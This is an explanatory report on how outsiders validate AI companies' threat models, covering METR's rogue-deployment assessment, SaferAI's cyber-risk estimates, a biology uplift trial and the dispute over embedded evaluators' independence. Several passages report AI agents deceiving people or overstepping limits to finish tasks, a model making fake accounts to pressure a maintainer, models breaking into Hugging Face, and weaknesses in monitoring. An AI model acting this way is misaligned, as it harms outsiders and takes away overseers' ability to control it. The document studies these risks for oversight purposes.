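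Team members, especially the more experienced ones, had already raised many of the main concerns when they first read the safety case individually. The later work mostly developed those concerns, but it dropped some, such as the possibility that a model might be partly able to scheme, whereas Google DeepMind had treated the ability as all or nothing. A company with little time could therefore learn a good deal from a few days of independent reading by experienced people, though it would learn less about how much each problem mattered.

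The team recommended that reviewers work out their own pathways and also decide, before reading the developer's view, which steps they find weakest. Two members also tried a formal method of weighing evidence, estimating how much more likely a test result would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They found that the method made them examine the evidence more carefully but that its results were not directly useful, and they recommended it only if time allowed.

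## Threat models built outside the companies, December 2025 to mid-2026

Barrett and colleagues worked out their own pathways to harm when they reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case. Most other reviewers started from a document in which the company had already chosen which harms to discuss, which pathways to list and what would count as low risk. Reviewers can question those choices, as METR did when it pointed out that Anthropic had considered only the full automation of research, but starting from a company's list makes it easy to overlook harms and pathways the company left out.

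An outsider who writes a threat model from scratch has to answer the same questions as the company. If the outsider arrives at the same pathways, the company's list is more likely to be complete, though both may have drawn on the same literature. If the outsider finds another pathway, the company has to explain why it left that pathway out.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), by Halstead and Righetti of GovAI, estimates how much harm AI could add through worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves from one machine to the next. It combines historical cases, a model of attackers' abilities and willingness, and a pilot survey of security experts and successful forecasters. Halstead and Righetti conclude that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite hacking tools, worms that damage data would plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra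 harm a year. They think this gives AI companies an initial reason to test whether their models can help attackers in this way.

An outside model can also show how much larger a feared harm is than anything on record. In a report listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that a cyberattack on the US power grid would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to be catastrophic. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

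### METR's question for four companies

In late 2025, METR decided to start assessing whole companies. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes a plan to periodically judge the risk of losing control of AI at each company and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

The first result was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published on May 19. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covers February 16 to March 16. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could launch a "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating on its own without human knowledge or approval. Anthropic had considered unauthorised copies of a model as one of its nine sabotage pathways in 2025. METR put its own version of the question to all four companies and decided what evidence to use to answer it.

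Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR also used its own tests, public documents, and the results of an exercise in which one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic to test the company's monitoring.

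METR then sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, all three of which an agent would need. The table draws on METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

| What METR asked | Main evidence | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what harmful actions could agents take? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, companies' accounts of how they used agents | Agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents. |
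| Motive: might agents attempt harmful actions? | Public and privately reported incidents, cheating in METR's tests, incentives in training | On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or seem to. |
| Opportunity: could an attempt succeed despite safeguards? | Facts about model design, companies' monitoring, experiments on misleading reasoning | Agents needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring it was likely to work. Monitoring systems caught many problems but varied in quality. |

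METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this reassurance to weaken substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

The researcher's work inside Anthropic supports both parts of that conclusion. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher found weaknesses in the monitoring. But monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. Current models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, so METR thought they would find the monitors very hard to defeat.

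In assessing motive, METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations or to tests for dangerous tendencies, which Anthropic had relied on heavily when it argued that Opus 4 was safe. METR looked mainly at what agents had done while working. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, and the bad behaviour it found was mostly aimed at completing a task. This suggests that an agent might start a small rogue deployment without any lasting dangerous goal, and a company that looked only for such goals could miss this possibility.

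The absence of worse incidents is reassuring only if companies would have noticed them and told METR. METR's summary also attaches no probability to "plausibly", so readers can't compare the risk with a numerical limit. The assessment covers one threat model at four companies over one month that ended two months before publication.

### What the companies could remove

METR wrote a private report for each company. It then wrote a public report, using only the non-public facts that the companies had approved for disclosure. No company had the right to approve the public report as a whole. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. By comparison, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's two reviews of its arguments that spring.

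The companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says that, apart from the cases it notes, the companies removed nothing important to those conclusions. It also says they removed a number of interesting supporting details without any note in the text, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about which details mattered.

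Until a company approved information for publication, it could also leave the project without METR telling anyone. This probably made it easier to recruit four competitors. But readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew, perhaps because it disliked its private report.

METR said it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the project's design and smaller decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader of the summary commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

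METR was still able to publish an unwelcome conclusion about all four companies, but the terms made the report less useful to a regulator or customer who wants to know which company has the weakest safeguards. METR stands by its findings but thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

### Putting numbers on a cyber attack

SaferAI, which had scored the companies' safety frameworks in 2025, tried to estimate harm in dollars. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) says that most structured work on AI risk scenarios had gone into safety cases. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), presents SaferAI's scenarios as more detailed and comprehensive than safety cases.

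In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model multiplies together the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

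To estimate each attack's chance of success, SaferAI split the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It assumed that an attack fails if any step fails. In one scenario, a criminal group steals a small company's data, encrypts the company's files and demands a ransom.

| Step | Chance of success without AI | Plausible range without AI | Most likely value with late-2025 AI |
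|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25% to 90% | 66% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20% to 90% | 61% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25% to 90% | 76% |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 70% to 95% | Not re-estimated |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50% to 80% | 70% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75% to 95% | Not re-estimated |
| Keeping remote control | 90% | 80% to 100% | Not re-estimated |
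| Sending the data out | 85% | 70% to 90% | Not re-estimated |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 60% to 90% | 82% |

Multiplying the nine estimates in the first column of figures gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds without AI. SaferAI assumed 10 groups, each making 200 attempts a year, and roughly $0.8 million of damage per success, which gives an expected damage of about $102 million a year.

Nobody has measured how much AI helps with each step, so SaferAI asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate it. It described AI systems by the hardest task they could solve on one of two benchmarks, either Cybench, which consists of hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. The experts estimated, for example, how likely an attacker would be to gain administrator rights with an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and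 highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

This took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for the small-company scenario alone, according to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values. SaferAI also ran the simulated experts on the small-company scenario to compare their answers with the human experts' answers. The last column of the table comes from the simulated experts. SaferAI did not ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success.

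SaferAI turned each estimate into a spread of possible values so that the final figure would reflect the uncertainty in the estimates. It then drew one value for every quantity, calculated the damage, and repeated this 100,000 times. Each repetition used a single expert's estimates, so that an expert who was pessimistic throughout would produce a pessimistic total.

In the small-company scenario, the most likely damage with late-2025 AI was about $103 million a year. The 5th to 95th percentile range was $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a factor of about 200.

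The $102 million and $103 million figures were calculated differently, so the small gap between them doesn't measure AI's effect. The first multiplies single estimates together, while the second is the peak of a lopsided spread of simulated results. Murray and colleagues found that average damage was higher with AI than without it in seven of the nine scenarios, including this one. It was lower for attacks on large companies and for state espionage, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges that left out some of the worst outcomes.

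The simulated experts may also have understated the risk to small companies. Their estimates for individual steps were close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total damage from AI, in some cases more than ten times the increase the simulated experts predicted.

The most useful result for a validator may be where attacks fail. Using the human estimates, SaferAI found that without AI, more attacks failed at gaining administrator rights than at spreading to other machines. With late-2025 AI, the order reversed. A company whose threat model relies on the difficulty of gaining administrator rights should therefore check that this obstacle still holds.

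### Testing one assumption in a laboratory

Experiments can sometimes replace expert guesses in threat models. Many biological threat models depend on whether AI can help a novice do practical laboratory work, as well as answer written questions about it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial of this.

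The study had 153 participants with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions for completing the tasks. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

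The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference means little because so few people succeeded, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because far fewer people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore too weak for a company to cite as proof that AI gave no help, or as evidence of safety.

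Other results suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, one of the three central tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so they could not rule out that AI slightly reduced success, but a fivefold improvement looked unlikely for these users and models.

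More than half of the novices in the trial's internet group, who worked without AI, managed to grow cells. The researchers had expected this to be difficult without a mentor, because it takes skills that people usually learn by watching. A threat model that treats growing cells as a strong barrier would need revising regardless of what AI can do.

Two funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The researchers consulted them about the design but gave them no authority over it. Because the Forum represents AI companies, it helps that the team registered its main measure and analysis plan before learning who had used AI.

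The result does not settle the question for current models. Most of the trial used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by the time the results came out, and much stronger models have followed. The older models often gave wrong answers on one of the central tasks, so a model that answers correctly might help considerably more.

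Users may also have become better at getting help from AI. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. A skilled attacker might use the same models more effectively. But the trial spared participants some real obstacles, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one project.

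### Can expert estimates be falsely precise?

SaferAI's figures rest on experts' judgements, some of which look unreliable. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently without taking that figure into account. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, some of whom doubted that more detailed models were worthwhile when data are sparse. The extra detail could create "a false sense of accuracy".

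Assuming that the estimates are independent can have the same effect. In an invented example, each of nine steps has either a 60% or a 90% chance of success, with both equally likely. If all nine are high or low together, the whole attack has either a 39% or a 1% chance of success. If each step varies separately, the highs and lows mostly cancel out, and the overall chance is between 5% and 8% about half the time. The second result looks more certain only because it assumes independence. Jackson and colleagues think AI abilities probably rise together, since a model good at writing malware is also likely to be good at hiding it.

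SaferAI's method keeps some of these connections by tying the estimates to benchmark results and drawing from one expert at a time. But in an online discussion, SaferAI acknowledged that treating the quantities as independent was a limitation. The method also holds defences constant, although companies that suffer more attacks would probably spend more on security.

A commenter in the same discussion argued for asking experts directly about total damage, so that they can allow for attackers rushing into a profitable crime or defenders responding to it. The commenter also thought that if experts agree on every small question but disagree about the total, the model doesn't show their disagreement. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that, when asked about the total, they may each imagine a different attack. It hopes to use both methods and compare them, which seems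 better than relying on either alone.

SaferAI argues more broadly that explicit numbers let people see exactly what they disagree about. It points to the Reactor Safety Study. The US nuclear regulator stopped trusting the study's overall risk figure in 1979, but the study had also found that seemingly minor events contributed heavily to the risk of a serious accident. The accident at Three Mile Island began with such an event that same year.

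Jackson and colleagues, who include several people from SaferAI, recommend building more than one model of the same risk. Two risk models might produce very different totals but both show that the same safeguard would help most. That shared result could guide spending on security even if neither total could justify releasing an AI model. They also caution that a risk model covering only some attacks produces an estimate closer to a minimum than to the full risk.

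These replies support using such models to find weak points and compare safeguards, but they don't show that the totals are right. SaferAI had not tested its models against real incidents, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

### What outsiders don't know

A company could object that an outsider's threat model leaves out facts that only the company has. SaferAI, for instance, assumes that attackers can use all of an AI system's dangerous abilities, because people still regularly get around the safeguards. This would overstate the risk from a well-protected model. SaferAI could include the chance of defeating the safeguards as a factor in its calculation, and a company with good evidence about that chance could supply it.

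AI companies don't have much of the other missing information either. Criminals rarely describe their failed attacks, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. A company's own estimate of cyber risk would have many of the same gaps.

Information from inside a company matters more when the threat comes from AI that the company itself is using. METR could conclude that monitoring was likely to work partly because the companies told it how their models were designed and said they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. METR could choose the question without the companies' help, but it needed their help to answer it. It also had to trust what they said, and in 2025 Anthropic had given it a wrong answer about how training affected Opus 4's reasoning, apparently by mistake.

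How much outsiders learn still depends on the terms of each project. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR had access only to Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which Anthropic could veto. Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic also supplied extensive non-public data.

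## Evaluators inside the companies and the dispute over independence, September and October 2026

Until mid-2026, most outside reviewers relied on documents and answers that a company chose to supply. In September, Anthropic promised to bring evaluators inside the company and give them access close to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Critics objected that the most likely evaluators had too many ties to the companies, and that a company could remove them at any time.

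### The incidents behind the promise

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When the Institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model did not attack any less often.

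Anthropic agreed to a METR investigation of incidents in which Claude models had acted on real computer systems during tests. METR's *Updates* list, which runs to November 5, includes no findings from the investigation.

Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report covered nine pathways to catastrophe, and none was an attack on an outsider during a safety test. This incident was far from catastrophic, so the omission was not clearly a mistake. But a test can evidently expose outsiders to harm, and a reviewer who reads only about how customers use a finished model has no reason to ask how testers contain a model.

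METR published an investigation of OpenAI's most serious incident, in which two of the company's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and examined how the AI agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post by Zvi Mowshowitz on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, compared the investigation with OpenAI's own technical report. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had left most of the important questions unanswered and had reflected little on its decisions and safety culture. METR's account was far more alarming. In his reading, the agents did strange things that nobody had trained them to do, and the people involved were unaware of much of it.

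Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught that behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo says this is too late, because a misaligned model might start a rogue deployment or poison its successor while only the company is using it. Apollo also argues that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and that nobody can learn this by testing the model alone. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo had been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain from making this argument, but the Hugging Face break-in supports the argument.

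Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the incidents, together with an apparent acceleration in AI progress, persuaded a number of researchers and company leaders that AI development should soon slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models during and after training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Is METR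 A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage.

Most of those duties are compliance checks or tests. Amodei did not specifically ask evaluators to judge whether Anthropic's threat models were complete. Still, an evaluator who can watch a model in training and talk to the people building it is much more likely to notice a pathway missing from those threat models than one who receives a finished report.

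### What Anthropic arranged

Anthropic announced on October 15 that METR's access had begun. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the six-person team received company hardware and workspace and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic said it aimed to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

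METR's staff had already been working at Anthropic since August 12, about a month before Amodei's promise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the first project, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The project took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people a little over eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. In 2025, METR had managed only one interview before it published its sabotage review.

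METR took no payment for this work. Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and charge for model use, and METR used most of them to analyse data.

METR publishes its own results. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions. However, Anthropic still had a veto over the review of its misalignment section that METR published five days after the announcement.

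Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, leads a partnership that Anthropic announced on September 18. Its staff will test models, attack them as an adversary would, assess their alignment and check their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. That would average $200 million a year from each, roughly 15 times what METR spent in 2025. But this is only an expectation, and "capacity" could include much besides evaluating Anthropic.

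Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that nobody had set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. There was also no settled way to fund them. Anthropic listed several things the evaluators might do with their access. Of these, finding a company's blind spots comes closest to validating a threat model. The specific tasks Anthropic assigned to Accenture are mostly tests.

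Anthropic also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as an evaluator. SecureBio has knowledge of biological threats that few organisations have, but it was among the experts who advised Anthropic on weapons risks for its May 2025 safeguards. If Anthropic now asked SecureBio to validate the resulting threat model, SecureBio would partly be checking its own advice. It could test an AI model's biological abilities without that problem.

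Anthropic was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### METR's rules for telling readers what is missing

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published its approach to risk assessment. METR lets a company remove confidential facts but keeps the right to tell readers about the removal. For the work METR published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

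This improves on the terms of METR's spring study of four companies, which let a company withdraw without METR telling anyone. Readers may still get little of the evidence, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret.

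Under Anthropic's policy for formal reviews of its Risk Reports, the reviewer would decide first what is confidential. In METR's embedded work, Anthropic decides.

Cotra had objected to arrangements of this kind three weeks before METR's statement. Cotra wrote that it was premature to talk about "verifying" or "auditing" claims about loss of control, because companies don't make standard, structured claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra concluded that the evidence should be public, because a field cannot develop safety standards while it relies on judgements that outsiders can't examine.

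The argument is stronger for AI than for a mature field. Readers can rely on a financial auditor's opinion without seeing every invoice, partly because accountants agree on what an audit involves. Two competent AI evaluators might disagree about the same internal data. METR itself warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The UK House of Commons committee on business and science then tried to see the unredacted report. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information (White, 2026). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

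### OpenAI's narrower version

Altman made his pledge on September 12. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI gives them access according to what each assessment needs, which can include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms of three of the assessments:

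- **Apollo Research** has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether a model could secretly work against its developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI also plans to have METR assess its monitoring.
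- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training. Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings.

Apollo's assignment is the closest of these to validation. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. In 2025, METR had to rely on Anthropic's answers about the effects of training. Apollo will get relevant training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training, so it can check at least part of the first claim itself.

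Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The limits on employee information protect OpenAI from rumour, but readers may learn of a worried employee's account only through a note that the company declined to confirm it.

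Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had picked good partners, but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company was retreating from it. He also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. METR's assignment is limited to one training run, which supports the complaint about access, since an evaluator with employee-level access would not normally be so restricted. However, a narrower assignment is easier to finish, and OpenAI called this a first phase.

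OpenAI also allowed a more limited exercise that autumn, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking its system for monitoring misaligned agents. METR announced on October 22 that they had found several new vulnerabilities. Separately, OpenAI proposed a voluntary scheme for reporting incidents publicly, with outside auditors for the more complex cases. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that Elon Musk suggested American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, but that some people think this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely.

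### The case that METR cannot check Anthropic

The bluntest objection was an essay Gyges published on September 16, a month before METR's access became public. Gyges answers "No" to the question in its title.

In Gyges's view, the most serious problem is that METR's people know Anthropic's people too well. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would generally be considered unfit to audit it, and so might one whose managers had lived with or dated the company's managers. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under such rules.

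Curi also reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluation groups too close to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out individuals at METR for ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement influential in AI safety.

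METR is also far smaller than the company it examines, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands, and Gyges doubts that more than a small fraction of them work directly on evaluating models. Even if METR were perfectly independent, it could not keep track of what Anthropic was doing, let alone restrain it. People in the field have made the same complaint. A statement quoted in *The situation we are in* describes METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development, and struggling even to read all the safety claims that companies make.

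Gyges values the free tokens that METR accepts from AI companies at many millions of dollars. Gyges also traces a less direct financial connection through Coefficient Giving, a major funder of nonprofit work on AI whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. When it was called Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR emerged. METR also recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had paid for at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone understood the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

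METR is inside Anthropic only with Anthropic's permission, and its staff know that Anthropic can remove them if they become too difficult. A bank can't send its supervisor away, and the supervisor's employer can punish the bank. Gyges argues that Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Industries that society trusts to regulate themselves, such as films and video games, mostly sell entertainment. Amodei says that AI threatens national security and human survival, and Gyges thinks a company that believes this should not choose its own overseer.

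METR's admission that it shaped its spring study partly to keep good relations with companies supports this last objection, and nobody had to threaten METR to influence the study.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI similarly told Curi that the voluntary measures as a whole are good but depend only on the companies' goodwill.

The blogger flyingpenguin questions METR's motives for wanting more access. *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* argues that an evaluator who presents a familiar problem as new, urgent and invisible from outside is also making a case for its own permanent role. Evaluators do benefit from such arguments, but that doesn't make the arguments wrong. METR could not have found the mistake about training in 2025 without questioning Anthropic about private records.

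### Firms with something to sell

A large professional firm avoids some of these problems. Accenture has far more staff than METR and depends less on Anthropic's goodwill to survive, and its employees presumably have fewer friends in AI safety. But it sells services built on the product it would evaluate.

Nine months before the evaluation partnership, Anthropic (2025) announced that it and Accenture were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which made Anthropic one of Accenture's select strategic partners. About 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, and the two companies would jointly invest in a centre inside Accenture to design new products for its clients. Accenture's consultants could therefore lose business if an Accenture evaluator concluded that Claude was unsafe.

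Anthropic's criteria of October 15 require evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could plausibly pass the dependence test because of its size. Anthropic's stricter rules for formal reviewers of Risk Reports prohibit any financial interest in Anthropic, and a joint business group looks very much like one. Brundage and colleagues would also object, since they want audit firms to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting.

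The partnership is easier to defend if Accenture mainly tests models, because others with the same access can repeat a test and catch a biased result. A judgement that a threat model is complete is much harder to check, so commercial ties matter more for that kind of work.

Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, also evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and leave out matters such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Firms like Accenture and Booz Allen may know more than AI safety specialists about how large organisations use software and where it fails.

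### What the defenders can say

Defenders of close ties usually argue that few people can do the work. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that former employees of frontier companies are well suited to judge what models can do. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows which questions to ask about training. But this is a better reason to hire former employees than to let them lead a review of their old employer. The cooling-off period proposed by Brundage and colleagues would limit the conflict of interest while keeping the expertise.

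METR acknowledges that it has conflicts of interest. Its policy is to reduce them where it can and disclose the rest in each assessment, and Gyges took the admission about social ties from METR's own disclosure. METR can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small income from advising the European AI Office. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments, more than five times its annual spending in 2025, so it should be better able to withstand losing a company's favour.

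These rules leave gaps. The donation rule covers employees of AI companies but not their investors, who are at the start of the chain that Gyges describes. Disclosing a friendship doesn't show readers whether it changed a finding. Gyges suggests that METR could pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public, which seems a cheap way to settle part of the dispute.

The size of METR's staff matters more for some jobs than for others. Its website lists 27 technical staff, so "a tiny fraction" probably understates how many could help with an assessment. A small team can read a risk argument closely, as six part-time reviewers did when they found serious gaps in Google DeepMind's safety case. Amodei also wanted evaluators to verify that the company keeps its commitments and to report incidents, which six people could do across a company of thousands only by sampling.

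METR's best answer to the charge of dependence is its published disagreements with Anthropic. In 2025 METR prompted the company to correct its account of training, and in May 2026 it found the company's evidence on automated research inadequate. In November, with its new access, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed a warning threshold that the company had treated as not yet crossed. By the bank supervisors' test of independence, METR has done better than QinetiQ did with the Nimrod.

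However, METR agreed in all three of those reviews that the risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody has yet seen METR tell Anthropic that a major model was too dangerous to use, or how Anthropic would respond if it did. On the present evidence, METR is a useful critic of Anthropic's reasoning but, as Gyges argues, not the equivalent of a bank supervisor.

Deeper access also makes evaluators a more attractive target for thieves. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access publicly available models, and attackers later probed its public systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. A small nonprofit that holds a frontier company's secrets needs security closer to the company's own, which is another reason for evaluators to work on company hardware.

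### Which kind of evaluator to trust with what

Nonprofits, professional firms, government institutes and internal teams have different weaknesses.

| Kind of evaluator | Expertise | Money | Access | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits, such as METR | Deep knowledge of misalignment and dangerous abilities, but few people | Donations, plus free tokens from companies | Close to an employee's at Anthropic, by agreement | None, but they can publish |
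| Professional firms, such as Accenture | Many staff and experience of how businesses use AI | Large budgets, with other business at stake | Embedded at Anthropic, by agreement | Only what a contract gives them |
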